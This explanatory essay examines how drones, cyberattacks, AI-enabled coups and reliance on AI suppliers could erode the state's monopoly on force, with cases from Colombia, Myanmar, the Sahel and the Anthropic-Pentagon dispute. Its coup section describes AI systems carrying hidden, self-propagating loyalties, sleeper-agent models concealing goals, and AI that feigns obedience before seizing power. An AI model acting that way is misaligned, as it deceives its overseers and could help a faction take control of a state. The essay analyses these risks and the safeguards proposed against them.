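# AI and the Erosion of the State's Monopoly on Violence

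## What the monopoly on violence means and how it can be lost

The monopoly on violence is a state's successful claim to be the only source of legitimate physical force in its territory. Artificial intelligence, used in drones, cyber tools and robotic forces, could give armed groups, companies or factions inside a government coercive power that rivals the state's. Coercive power is the ability to make others comply by using or threatening force.

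### Weber's definition

The idea of a state monopoly on violence is older than the phrase. Jean Bodin, writing during the French wars of religion, argued that a commonwealth needs one supreme authority. In the next century, Thomas Hobbes argued that people escape a war of all against all only by giving up private force to a common power. The modern wording comes from *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture to students in Munich in which the German sociologist Max Weber (1919) defined the state as "a human community" that "(successfully) claims the monopoly of the legitimate ..." within a given territory.

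Weber defined the state by its means because its ends do not distinguish it from other organizations. States have taken on almost every kind of task, and others have performed each of those tasks too. Force is the means specific to the state, though it is neither the only one states use nor the usual one.

In Weber's definition, "community" covers both rulers and ruled, and Weber adds that the ruled must actually obey. "Successfully" excludes a government in exile, which claims the monopoly but cannot enforce it. "Territory" means that a state can have the monopoly in its capital but lack it in a border province. "Legitimate" is the word readers most often misunderstand. Weber meant force that people consider legitimate, whether out of tradition, devotion to a leader or belief in the law, and was not saying that they are right to consider it so. People other than the state's own agents may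 use force, but only as far as the state permits.

The phrase therefore combines three things that don't always occur together: having the most force, being the only body entitled to authorise force, and being obeyed. The political theorist Billy Christmas, in *Rights, Uncertainty, and State Capacity*, separates the first two by imagining a protection firm that has no competitors left. The firm has a de facto monopoly because only it can enforce anyone's rights, but it has no de jure monopoly because it claims no special right to its position. In real cases, an occupying army may have the most force in a province whose people think it has no right to be there. A recognised government may have the sole legal right to authorise force in districts its police are afraid to enter, while the residents obey a local strongman who settles their disputes.

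A crime wave does not end the state's monopoly on violence, because robbers break the state's rules without offering any of their own, and their victims still call the police. A rebel court with its own police undermines the monopoly even if it hurts far fewer people, because it asserts a right to judge and punish that does not come from the state, and people who bring it their disputes treat that right as real. Crime can do the same damage, but only if it goes unpunished for so long that people stop looking to the state at all.

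### Bodyguards, contractors, cartels and militias

A licensed bodyguard fits Weber's account easily because the state grants the permission to use force, sets its limits and can take it back. A military contractor formally has the same standing, but it fits a second condition in Weber's account less well. Rulers built the modern state by taking weapons, money and buildings away from the vassals and officials who had owned them, until no official personally owned the "war machines" he controlled. A contractor owns its equipment, much like the feudal vassal who brought his own to war. How much this matters depends on whether the state could manage if the contractor withdrew.

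A cartel that taxes a town may be no more than a well-organised extortion racket. It becomes a rival authority when it provides something like government in return, by punishing thieves, ruling on debts and deciding who may open a shop. This can be true even if the townspeople obey only from fear. Weber thought that fear and hope were much of the reason people obey any ruler, and the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, whom Christmas quotes, remarked that in a place "rather smoothly run by the Mafia" she might feel as safe as people do under many governments.

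A state can tolerate a militia and still hold the monopoly on violence if it could withdraw that toleration and enforce the withdrawal. In much of Colombia nobody knew whether the state could do this, because for years it did not seriously try. A law of 1968 let private citizens form self-defence militias. The supreme court struck it down in 1989, and the president outlawed such groups a month later, but in 1994 a new law allowed a form of armed neighbourhood watch. The paramilitaries kept growing throughout. Salvatore Mancuso, one of their leaders, later said that they had performed the functions of a state in the areas they held: "we were the ones collecting taxes, we delivered justice".

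### Why a state may leave the monopoly incomplete

The standard explanations for an incomplete monopoly are rough terrain, poverty and weak government. *The Monopoly of Violence* (2013), by Acemoglu, Robinson and Santos, proposes a political one. In its model, a politician facing re-election decides whether to clear paramilitaries out of the areas they control. The paramilitaries have their own policy preferences and can coerce voters, so a politician with similar preferences loses votes by removing them. Paramilitaries should therefore last longer where they deliver votes, especially where the politician would otherwise have done badly.

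Acemoglu and colleagues could test this in Colombia because the paramilitaries there entered national politics at a known moment. Most of them had united in 1997 under the name AUC, and in 2001 their leaders signed a secret pact with politicians. The researchers counted paramilitary attacks per 1,000 inhabitants in each municipality between 1997 and 2001 and classed the top quarter as high-presence areas. They then compared how voting changed there and elsewhere over five elections from 1991 to 2006. After the pact, the senate vote for new "third parties", many of them linked to the paramilitaries, rose about 16 percentage points more in the high-presence areas. The average for such parties had been about 25 per cent. Controlling for geography, poverty and earlier political leanings reduced the gap to about 12 points in 2002 and 8 in 2006. Guerrilla presence had no consistent effect.

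The evidence that the state then left these groups alone is weaker. Among 319 municipalities with paramilitary activity before the 2002 election, attacks in 2003–2005 were more frequent where Álvaro Uribe, the new president, had won a larger share of the vote. But this result was only marginally significant, and a placebo test on earlier years gave an effect of similar size. The second prediction was better supported. The link between Uribe's vote and paramilitary survival was significantly stronger where the conservative candidate of 1998 had done poorly, and the placebo test showed no such pattern.

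Acemoglu and colleagues report correlations, do not allege any formal coalition, and note that Uribe extradited 14 paramilitary leaders. Attacks are an awkward measure of control, since a group that nobody resists has little need to attack, though figures on displaced people gave similar results. The work still seems to support the modest lesson that an armed group's survival does not prove that the state was unable to defeat it. In the model, the bargain works only with groups content to run their own district. A group that wants to take the capital, as the FARC guerrillas did, gives any government a reason to fight.

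### Whether a cyberattack is violence

In 2024 criminals encrypted the computers of Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack* lists 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 elective procedures postponed at the two worst-affected hospital trusts. The trusts could no longer match blood for transfusions and had to use O-type for everyone. A year later one of them said the attack had caused a long wait for a blood test result, which contributed to a patient's death. Claims Journal (2025) called this the first known case in which health officials had publicly confirmed such a link, while Satter and Vicens of Reuters called it one of the first.

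Whether the attackers used physical force depends on how one defines violence. Rid (2012) argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* that an act of cyber war would have to be potentially lethal, instrumental and political, and that none had ever occurred. In the debate that followed, the strategist John Stone objected that Rid had failed to separate violence, force and power. Rid noted in his reply, *More Attacks, Less Violence*, that German uses the single word *Gewalt* for all three. Weber's own term comes from the same root.

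Finlay (2018), in *Just War, Cyber War, and the Concept of Violence*, argues that an act is violent when the attacker intends destructive harm and chooses a technique meant to stop the victim from escaping or defending against it. This definition includes slipping poison into a friend's tea, which would not count as violence if violence meant injury by sudden and forceful action. Finlay thinks that exclusion seems wrong. The definition also covers starving a city by siege and Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges while hiding from the software that should have caught it. It does not cover hacking a bank account, because the thief gains what the victim loses rather than destroying it.

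Ransomware in a hospital falls between these. The ransom is a kind of theft, but the attackers extract it by disabling something patients need, which looks more like a siege than a burglary. Egloff and Shires (2021), in *The better angels of our digital nature*, define violence as intentional and proximate harm to bodies, emotional life or communities. They treat harm as intended if the attacker could reasonably have foreseen it, so wanting only money would not be an excuse. They developed the definition for operations by states, and they admit that it sets no lower limit on harm and that a repressive government could use it against its opponents.

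Some governments have taken a similar position in international law. CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, part of a legal reference work from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, reports Costa Rica's view that encrypting data with ransomware is an attack under the law of war even if the damage is temporary. On the separate question of when one state has used force against another, CCDCOE's *Use of force* lists France and the Netherlands as accepting that a cyber operation without physical effects may count as force if it is serious enough.

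It seems reasonable, then, to count a cyberattack as force if it foreseeably endangers lives, but not if it only copies files. Whether an attack counts as force matters less to the state's monopoly, though, than one might expect. The extortionists who attacked Synnovis claimed no right to run London's hospitals and made no rules that anyone went on obeying.

### The case for a monopoly, and the danger in it

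The usual argument for letting one body hold this much power is that it protects people. Most people are not aggressors, but Christmas argues that without a common authority, nobody can tell how a neighbour will react to an accusation or an injury, so even peaceful people have grounds to treat one another as threats and to act first. Promises do not help, since people who could trust one another to keep them could already trust one another not to attack. A body strong enough to make its threats credible to everyone removes this uncertainty, because force then comes from few sources and follows known procedures.

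Market anarchists reply that competing protection firms would settle disputes peacefully, because fighting is bad for business. Christmas thinks this would fail if the trade attracts people who are good at violence and not very worried about its risks, or if the firms trust each other too little at the start.

A stronger objection is that the monopolist may be the main danger. John Locke mocked the idea that people would protect themselves from polecats and foxes by submitting to a lion, and governments carried out most of the worst mass killings of the twentieth century. Predictability does not remove this danger, because a tyrant can be predictable. The argument from uncertainty supports a monopoly only where something holds the monopolist to its own rules. Courts and elections help to do this, as does the ruler's dependence on soldiers and officials, whose obedience, Weber observed, has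 to be secured with pay and honour as well as belief in the ruler's legitimacy.

### Three routes of loss

The most familiar way for a state to lose the monopoly is for rivals to arm themselves. Rebels, gangs and cartels have always done this, and some now do it with drones. This is diffusion, the spread of coercive power to more and smaller actors.

A state can also hand its functions to companies, which reverses the process by which Weber thought the modern state arose. The state keeps its legal right to authorise force but gradually loses the ability to use force without a supplier's consent. The dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon over military uses of Anthropic's models raises this problem.

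A faction, such as a group of officers or a leader's inner circle, can also capture the state's own forces. Weber had just watched new leaders take over the German state in the revolution of 1918, "through usurpation or election", and noted that they acquired its staff and equipment whole. There may still be one army and one police force afterwards, so a count of armed groups would show no change. The monopoly can survive the loss of public control over it. It may also lose its legitimacy, in which case, strictly speaking, it no longer meets Weber's definition and is only a monopoly of strength. This kind of capture leads towards concentration, the gathering of coercive power in fewer hands.

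Three tests apply to any alleged case of erosion, whichever route it takes. The first is whether the actor can defeat state forces locally and keep doing so after the state responds, which a single successful raid on a barracks does not show. The second is whether it can hold ground and make rules that people plan their lives around. The third is whether those people accept its force as rightful. This is the hardest to judge from outside, because frightened people and contented ones may behave alike, but bringing disputes to the actor unprompted is some evidence of acceptance. Colombia's paramilitaries made rules over large areas, by Mancuso's account, but their strength against the army went largely untested because the government had reasons not to test it. A ransomware gang fails all three tests. A faction that has captured the army can defeat local resistance and impose rules from its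 first day, so the remaining question is whether anyone regards its orders as binding.

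## Armed groups with drones

Small armed drones are the clearest current example of rivals arming themselves against the state. *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), a review by ACLED, which records political violence worldwide, counts 469 non-state armed groups that used drones in attacks at least once in the previous five years. They include insurgents, militias, gangs and cartels, and 58 of them carried out their first drone attack in 2025. Armed groups operated drones in at least 17 countries that year.

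The figure of 469 counts every group that has ever used drones, so a militia that dropped one homemade bomb in 2022 counts the same as a group that attacks every week. ACLED calls the growth since 2020 exponential, but only 58 of these groups started in 2025. The other 411 must have started earlier, most of them probably between 2021 and 2024, at an average of about 100 a year. If so, fewer groups took up drones in 2025 than in an average year of that period.

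Counts of attacks are a better guide to how heavily groups use drones. ACLED counted 1 attack in Colombia in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, and the country's defence ministry gives higher numbers. For Mexican cartels, *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports 5 attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023, when its data end. Some of these attacks may have hit rival gangs or villagers, so a steep rise does not mean that armed groups are beating an army. Myanmar and the Sahel are better places to look for evidence of that.

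### Myanmar's army catches up

Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government in February 2021, and hundreds of armed groups, some long established and others new, have fought it since. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, found that Myanmar has one of the world's highest rates of drone use by such groups. The study attributes the groups' rapid adoption of drones to commercial parts, freely available knowledge, improvised production and networks through which they taught one another.

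Myanmar's resistance first used an armed drone in December 2021. By mid-2025 it had carried out more than 2,100 drone strikes in over 600 places, according to ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025). The true number is probably higher, because ACLED counts several strikes on one place in one day as a single event and records strikes during a battle as part of that battle. Most resistance groups had no jets or helicopters, so drones were their only aircraft. Between 2022 and 2024, drones helped them go on the offensive and capture large areas, especially in the north-east.

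Myanmar's army then copied the resistance by setting up a drone unit in early 2024, with training support from China and Russia. It also put jammers in almost all its major bases and asked China to stop exporting parts to the resistance. The price the resistance groups paid for farm drones rose from about $3,000 in 2023 to about $6,250 by 2025. The resistance's drone strikes declined from late 2024, and one small group went back to fighting on the ground after losing seven drones to jamming. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* (2026) attributes 40 drone strikes to the army and 12 to the resistance's People's Defence Forces in a tally up to 25 February 2026.

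Myanmar's army still has its jets, and it carried out 1,134 airstrikes in the first five months of 2025, up from 197 in the same months of 2023. ACLED doubts that the airstrikes will win back lost territory, since the army is short of soldiers and fighting on many fronts. But they destroy clinics, markets and schools, which makes it hard for resistance groups to govern the areas they hold.

### The Sahel

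In the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, the military governments of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger are fighting jihadist groups and, in northern Mali, Tuareg separatists. *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) is the fullest account of the drones in these wars. It records 245 incidents in seven countries between September 2023 and July 2026, 69 per cent of them against fixed sites such as bases and militia camps. "AI-Enabled" in the title refers to the researchers' use of AI to simulate attacks and defences.

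JNIM, al-Qaeda's regional affiliate, began its drone campaign in September 2023 by dropping two bombs from a quadcopter on a rival militia in central Mali, but neither went off (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones*, Reuters, 2026). The separatists, now called the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), started about ten months later and improved faster. By mid-2025 they could damage armoured vehicles.

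Three much larger operations took place in the first half of 2026. In January fighters from the Islamic State's Sahel branch attacked the main military airfield in Niamey, Niger's capital, and damaged at least three hangars. Sources disagree on whether their drones struck anything or only scouted. In March the FLA launched about 25 drones at an army camp at Gao airport in Mali. A Russian air-defence system reportedly shot down 12 of them, and satellite images taken the next day showed no major damage. On 25 and 26 April the FLA and JNIM attacked several Malian towns at once and seized parts of Kidal, in the far north, where they briefly held the control station for the government's large drones.

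Defenders rarely had anything designed to stop a drone. Lyammouri and Milnes found only ten incidents in the whole record in which a counter-drone system engaged the attackers. In another 18, defenders fired small arms or used aircraft, with five confirmed shootdowns. The record is therefore mostly evidence of what drones can do to an undefended site, and it offers much less evidence of how armed groups would fare against a state that had prepared for them.

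Reuters has published newer counts. ACLED recorded 187 drone attacks by JNIM from 2023 to mid-November 2026, or 235 including those by the FLA and its predecessors. It also recorded 15 by the Islamic State's West Africa branch since 2024. The two datasets cover different groups and countries, so these totals cannot be compared with the 245 incidents to measure growth since July. Corey-Boulet and colleagues write that the insurgents have taken away governments' air superiority, and quote Milnes as saying that the state used to have "the monopoly of the sky".

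The governments have lost that monopoly, but they still have air power. Africa Corps, a Russian defence ministry force with about 2,500 men in Mali, has stepped up its strikes to regain the momentum it lost in April. *Russia's Africa Corps deploys new drone in Mali as strikes increase* (Lewis, 2026) cites an analysis by Conflict Insights Group, a research organisation, which found that the overall pace of air and drone strikes in Mali had more than doubled since April. Recorded deaths from them rose by nearly 150 per cent.

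Kidal comes closest to passing the test for local victory set out earlier. The army had retaken the town in November 2023 with help from Russian mercenaries, then lost it again in April. In October, allAfrica's *Who Wins From Ukraine's Drones in Mali?* (2026) still counted the town among the government's losses. The Niamey attack does not pass, because the fighters damaged an airfield but did not hold it.

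Drones can help an armed group govern only indirectly, by making it dangerous for the state to send convoys or keep a garrison nearby. They cannot collect taxes or hear disputes. ACLED says that the advances of JNIM and similar groups are eroding governments' legitimacy among local people, but it gives no measure of this. People who lose faith in their government also do not necessarily accept the rebels' authority instead.

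### What defence costs

*Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* (Allen 2026) argues that easier access to drones has given non-state actors an advantage and that African governments need layered defences. Such defences can run out of ammunition. Suppose a site has six interceptors ready, as Lyammouri and Milnes assume for a well-equipped base, and each has an illustrative 90 per cent chance of destroying its target. The site is fairly safe against one drone. If 25 arrive together, the interceptors destroy 5.4 on average (6 × 0.9) and about 20 get through, compared with 19 if the interceptors never missed.

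The insurgents' drones cost far less than the defences against them. Corey-Boulet and colleagues put the drones at a few hundred dollars each. At $500 apiece, 25 of them would cost $12,500. Lyammouri and Milnes put an integrated defence, which combines sensors with jammers and interceptors, at $2 million for one site and $400,000 a year after that.

This comparison makes the defender's position look worse than it is. A government considering buying the equipment should compare its price with the value of what it protects, and a single military aircraft may be worth $20 million. The harder problem is that the government has many sites to protect and the attacker can choose among them. Not every drone that gets through does much harm, however. The attack on Gao used 25 drones, about half of which reportedly reached the camp or failed on the way, and the damage was too slight to show clearly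 in satellite images.

Lyammouri and Milnes built a simulation to estimate what better defences would achieve. It subjects one site to a year of attacks like those in the record and replays the year 10,000 times, varying conditions such as the number of drones and the skill of the pilots. They ran it for military bases, mines, pipelines and urban sites at several levels of equipment.

In the simulation, integrated defences cut expected losses by 48 to 89 per cent, depending on the type of site. Pipelines benefited least because nobody can guard every point along hundreds of kilometres of pipe. An undefended base suffered 21 deaths a year on average, and a base with integrated defences about 3. The benefits shrank as the threat grew. After one year of the growth that the researchers project, losses on a defended pipeline were roughly the same as on an undefended pipeline today, while losses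 at a defended base were still about 68 per cent lower than at an undefended base today.

These results come from a model, not a trial. Almost none of the sites in the record had the equipment, so its simulated performance depends on evidence from other wars and on the researchers' judgement. Nobody has yet documented a drone strike on a mine in the Sahel, and the recorded pipeline attacks used hand-placed explosives. Lyammouri and Milnes call the results illustrative and warn against basing any purchase directly on them.

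### What AI adds

Everything described so far could have happened without AI. News reports called the Gao attack a swarm, and Lyammouri and Milnes adopt the word but use it to mean only a large coordinated launch. In the strict sense, a swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another in flight. The Gao launch does not meet that definition, since 18 pilots flew the 25 drones. Lyammouri and Milnes estimate from Ukrainian training data that the attack took about 8,600 hours of training and a wider team of about 54 people, and that preparations may have begun as early as July 2024. A group whose drones could coordinate themselves would presumably have needed far fewer pilots.

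Pilots in the region have also become more skilled. Among attacks where Lyammouri and Milnes could judge the pilot, the share showing only basic skill fell from 71 per cent in 2024 to 43 per cent in 2025, while the share showing advanced skill rose from 3 to 16 per cent. Kempkey and colleagues, in their review of how smaller wars could lead to catastrophes, also conclude that human skill, not knowledge of AI, has spread from conflict zones so far. They cite reports that people linked to cartels joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly drones, though cartel attacks had multiplied before those reports appeared.

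Public evidence could miss some use of AI. On video, a drone following a moving truck looks much the same whether a pilot or a tracking program is steering it. Lyammouri has claimed that armed groups use AI tools that run without an internet connection. If so, the companies that made the tools would find it hard to detect or stop their use. But a group could use such tools for translation or propaganda as easily as for drones, so the claim does not establish what role, if any, AI plays in the attacks.

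Reports from the war in Ukraine describe autonomous killings, in which a drone attacks without a person approving the particular strike. Both states in that war have large arms industries, but armed groups in the Sahel have already adopted one technology from it, the armed first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. These drones became common in Ukraine in 2023, and JNIM was flying them in Burkina Faso by February 2025. Autonomous drones could spread in the same way, although none of the six types of drone attack that Lyammouri and Milnes document is autonomous.

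Anthropic's September 2026 account described developers who used AI to write software for attack drones, which is more direct evidence that AI can help someone make a weapon. A small armed group may find it harder to recruit programmers than pilots. If AI can do the programming, the long training behind the attack on Gao may be a poor guide to what later attacks will require.

Kempkey and colleagues expect something similar for terrorism in general. They think AI help with planning will probably make attacks more frequent and more successful, though the physical work of carrying them out remains a barrier. This prediction depends on armed groups getting capable models, perhaps open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. They do not estimate how large either increase would be.

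In 2018, Brundage, Avin and colleagues warned in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that AI could let people with little skill carry out attacks that once needed experts. So far, armed groups in the Sahel have instead trained people to become experts.

### Soldiers, sponsors and weak governments

States' share of the world's violence has risen, whereas one might expect it to fall if drones were moving force out of their hands. ACLED finds that government forces took part in 74 per cent of violent events in 2025, the highest share in its six years of global coverage. State forces also carried out 35 per cent of violence against civilians, up from 20 per cent in 2020.

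These figures are evidence against a simple decline in states' monopolies on violence, but they do not show that states still have them. Some of the violence comes from the war between Russia and Ukraine, which is fought between two armies and reached its highest level since 2022. An army under siege by rebels also adds to the count whenever it fights back, though a state with a secure monopoly would seldom need to fight at home.

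JNIM is a better test of how much drones matter, because it uses them more than any other group in the region. Lyammouri and Milnes found that by July 2026 JNIM had shown no new drone capability for over a year. Its largest advance, the April offensive with the FLA, came during that period. Analysts told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that JNIM did increase its one-way drone attacks in 2026, though it had already used such drones in 2025.

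Fighters on the ground explain part of that. Footage the FLA released from Kidal shows only four drone strikes in the whole operation. Documented assaults that combined drones with ground troops involved between 10 and 300 fighters. Such assaults make up 16 per cent of the simulated attacks on military bases but cause 65 per cent of the expected casualties. The casualty figure is partly due to the model's assumption that a large ground force usually succeeds even after the defenders have stopped its drone.

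Foreign states have helped too. An FLA spokesman told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that Ukrainians trained its members on a 30-day course outside Mali in 2023. Ukraine wants to hurt Russian forces wherever they are. allAfrica, citing CNN, reports that about fifteen Ukrainian drone specialists are with the FLA in northern Mali, and one Ukrainian operator said they had helped take Kidal. Ukraine's foreign ministry denies supporting illegal armed groups. The allAfrica analysis argues that fifteen specialists cannot change the character of the fighting. That is probably right about the war as a whole, but a few good instructors could make a big difference to a drone unit with 18 pilots.

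A sponsor that supplied drones in bulk would matter more. Lyammouri and Milnes think the groups already have the skill for more damaging attacks but lack the drones. Ukraine made an estimated 2.2 million drones in 2024, and no group in the Sahel has the industry or the backer to approach that number.

As Lyammouri and Milnes stress, the wars come from failures of government, local grievances and disputes over who has authority, all of which existed before the drones. Myanmar illustrates the limits of a better defence against drones. Its army made the resistance's drones less effective within about a year of setting up its own drone unit, but by mid-2025 it had yet to reverse many of the gains the resistance had made since the coup.

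## Companies and factions that control AI

The armed groups in Myanmar and the Sahel needed trained drone pilots, and fighters on the ground to take towns. A company, or a faction inside a government, might one day need far fewer people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues in detail that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a state, including an established democracy.

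### The argument for AI-enabled coups

The argument begins with rulers' dependence on other people. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to keep the economy going, and plotters need many of the same people. Because these people can refuse, power stays somewhat spread across society. Weber made a similar point about the pay and honour that rulers owe their staff. But plotters have never needed everyone. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those could stop the rest of the army from intervening.

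The next premise is that AI could do these people's work. Forethought describes systems far more capable than those of 2025. They would surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and could control robots that fully replace soldiers. Forethought writes that many researchers and industry leaders think such systems could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. It calculates that if these systems used computing power as efficiently as the human brain, one AI project could run 1 to 10 billion copies by 2030. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would equal 5 to 50 billion workers.

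Forethought argues that very few people may control this workforce. Only a handful of organisations build the most capable models, and a few people lead each organisation. Rising costs or a government takeover could reduce the number of organisations further. If AI starts to automate AI research, the leading project could pull far ahead of its rivals.

Those few people would therefore be able to take power without persuading the soldiers and officials who could once have stopped them. How likely this is depends on whether any of them wants to try and whether others notice in time.

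Forethought describes three conditions that would raise the risk. The first is AI that is loyal to one leader, which can happen without deception. In one scenario, a government hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The makers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but never decide which takes priority, so the robots carry out some illegal orders.

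AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. A chief executive who had replaced all the company's engineers with obedient AI systems could tell those systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models. That generation would do the same to its successors, until the loyalty reached systems used by the army. Researchers have already built demonstration models, called sleeper agents, that conceal a goal until they can act on it.

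The remaining condition is exclusive access. A few executives or officials could keep the strongest capabilities to themselves, perhaps for security reasons, and so have help with planning, hacking or weapons design that nobody else has.

Open loyalty seems the most plausible of these dangers, because it only requires someone with legal authority over the army to insist on obedience. A hidden loyalty would have to survive repeated training and testing by people looking for it, and a laboratory demonstration is weak evidence that it could.

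### Taking the state's forces or building new ones

Plotters could take over a state's existing forces, either by commanding robots that obey them or by hacking into the army's autonomous systems. A private group could also build its own armed force. Forethought describes a scenario in which AI would design new autonomous weapons quickly and without human workers who might alert the authorities.

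Capturing a state's military looks easier than building a private army. The state has already paid for the weapons and bases, and a head of state who attempts capture starts with a recognised right to command. Someone building a private army has to obtain land, metal and electricity without anyone asking what they are for.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes ways AI could lead to the death of almost all humans, and includes a story about a robotics company at war with its government. The story is useful for working out what the company would need, though it is not evidence that such a war is likely. If the company made most of a country's robots, police could still arrest its managers early on, and soldiers could occupy its factories. It could resist only once it had enough armed machines to defend the places where it builds and repairs them,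 and a government that understood this would act before then.

The company's chances would improve if its robots were already working in ports, power stations and barracks, and if it could still control them after selling them. It would then be taking over the state's forces as much as building its own. Even if it won, the company would pass only the first of the three tests set out earlier, which is to defeat state forces locally and keep doing so. It would still have to make rules that people lived by. Robots might enforce those rules, but they could not make people accept the company's authority as rightful.

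### Objections and safeguards

One objection is that rivals will have AI too. Forethought agrees that the danger is much greater if one project is far ahead, but thinks it is still serious if several companies have similar capabilities. The objection is strongest for scenarios that depend on exclusive access to AI. It is much weaker when a head of state buys ordinary military AI and demands that it obey, because that leader only needs an advantage over people in their own country.

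Another objection is that a careful plotter would not rely on machines that might disobey. Forethought accepts that people are less likely to attempt a coup with AI that is obviously unreliable, but it worries about AI that appears obedient. A coup using such systems might succeed for a while, until the systems took power for themselves.

A third objection is that automation will be gradual, which gives soldiers and officials time to resist being replaced. Forethought also expects automation to take time, but thinks competition between armies could rush it. A few battalions have sometimes been enough to stage a coup, so the danger could arrive well before armies are fully automated.

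Forethought wants AI developers to:

- train their systems to refuse to help with coups, and write the same rule into government contracts
- search models, training data and code for hidden loyalties
- build security that holds even against the company's own executives
- share strong capabilities with several independent bodies.

It recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and ensure that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. It also advises against a centralised national AI project unless other risks make one necessary.

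Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to taking power. But it argues that one side alone cannot remove independent oversight or limits built into the technology, and that a leader who never sees a clear opportunity may never try.

### What robots can do now

Much of this argument depends on robots that can replace soldiers. Forethought itself says that robots would need significant technological progress to match people at every task, but carmakers have already tested humanoid robots in factories.

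A production line is an easy place for a robot to work because the tasks repeat and nobody is trying to stop the robot. Small error rates also compound over a job with many steps. If each of ten steps had a 95 per cent chance of success and could not be retried, the whole job would succeed about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰).

Fighting on a battlefield is much harder for robots. Nobody has shown that they can hold a street against people shooting at them and jamming their signals, or tell fighters from civilians while doing so. A robot army would also need repairs and power for months. Drones avoid some of these problems by flying, but the operation that took Kidal relied heavily on ground fighters.

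Cost may be a smaller obstacle. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. The premise about robot soldiers is unproven, but the present limits of robots are weak evidence that it will remain unproven.

### When a state rents its means of force

Barrett-Taylor and Ford, in *Eroding Sovereignty in the Age of “War as a Service”* (2025), argue that states are already losing control of force with their governments' consent. Armies have always bought weapons from private makers, but they owned the ships and guns they bought. They now rent much of what they use to find targets and send orders. Data may pass through one company's cables to another's data centre, where a third company's model analyses it.

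Each company can set terms for its service, which works only while the company maintains it. A state may therefore have the sole legal right to order a strike but be unable to carry it out unless several firms keep their systems running. For this reason, Barrett-Taylor and Ford call the state's authority over violence conditional. They add that a platform provider is harder to dismiss than a mercenary, because governments rely on the same infrastructure for everything from tax collection to war.

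Their examples of failure are accidents, such as an expired verification key or an outage at Amazon's cloud service. An accident can stop an operation, but it doesn't let the company choose which operations go ahead. The stronger claim, that a supplier could use its position to constrain a state, requires a case in which a supplier refused something, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon.

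### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The terms governing the Pentagon's use always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

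Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for each. He said AI could combine scattered records, many of which the government can legally buy, into a full picture of anyone's life. Autonomous weapons might become vital to national defence, he said, but current models were not reliable enough to run them. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same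 day. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk under two different laws.

The Pentagon argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said that Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call in real time for any exception to the company's two limits. He also cited questions that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports linked the questions to the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

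On 27 August the U.S. District Court struck down one designation, along with the wider bans. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. It also found that Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and could not change a model or switch it off after delivery. The two limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

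A federal appeals court upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports how the court answered the point that Anthropic has no off switch. The court said that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This is close to Barrett-Taylor and Ford's argument that a state that needs constant updates depends on whoever makes them.

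The rulings conflict less over supply-chain law than their results suggest, because they applied different laws. The law in the August case concerned an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. The appeals court read the other law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. It had "no quarrel" with the August decision on the narrower law. The courts do disagree about why the government acted. The August court attributed the action to Anthropic's public criticism, while the appeals court attributed it to the company's refusal of a contract term.

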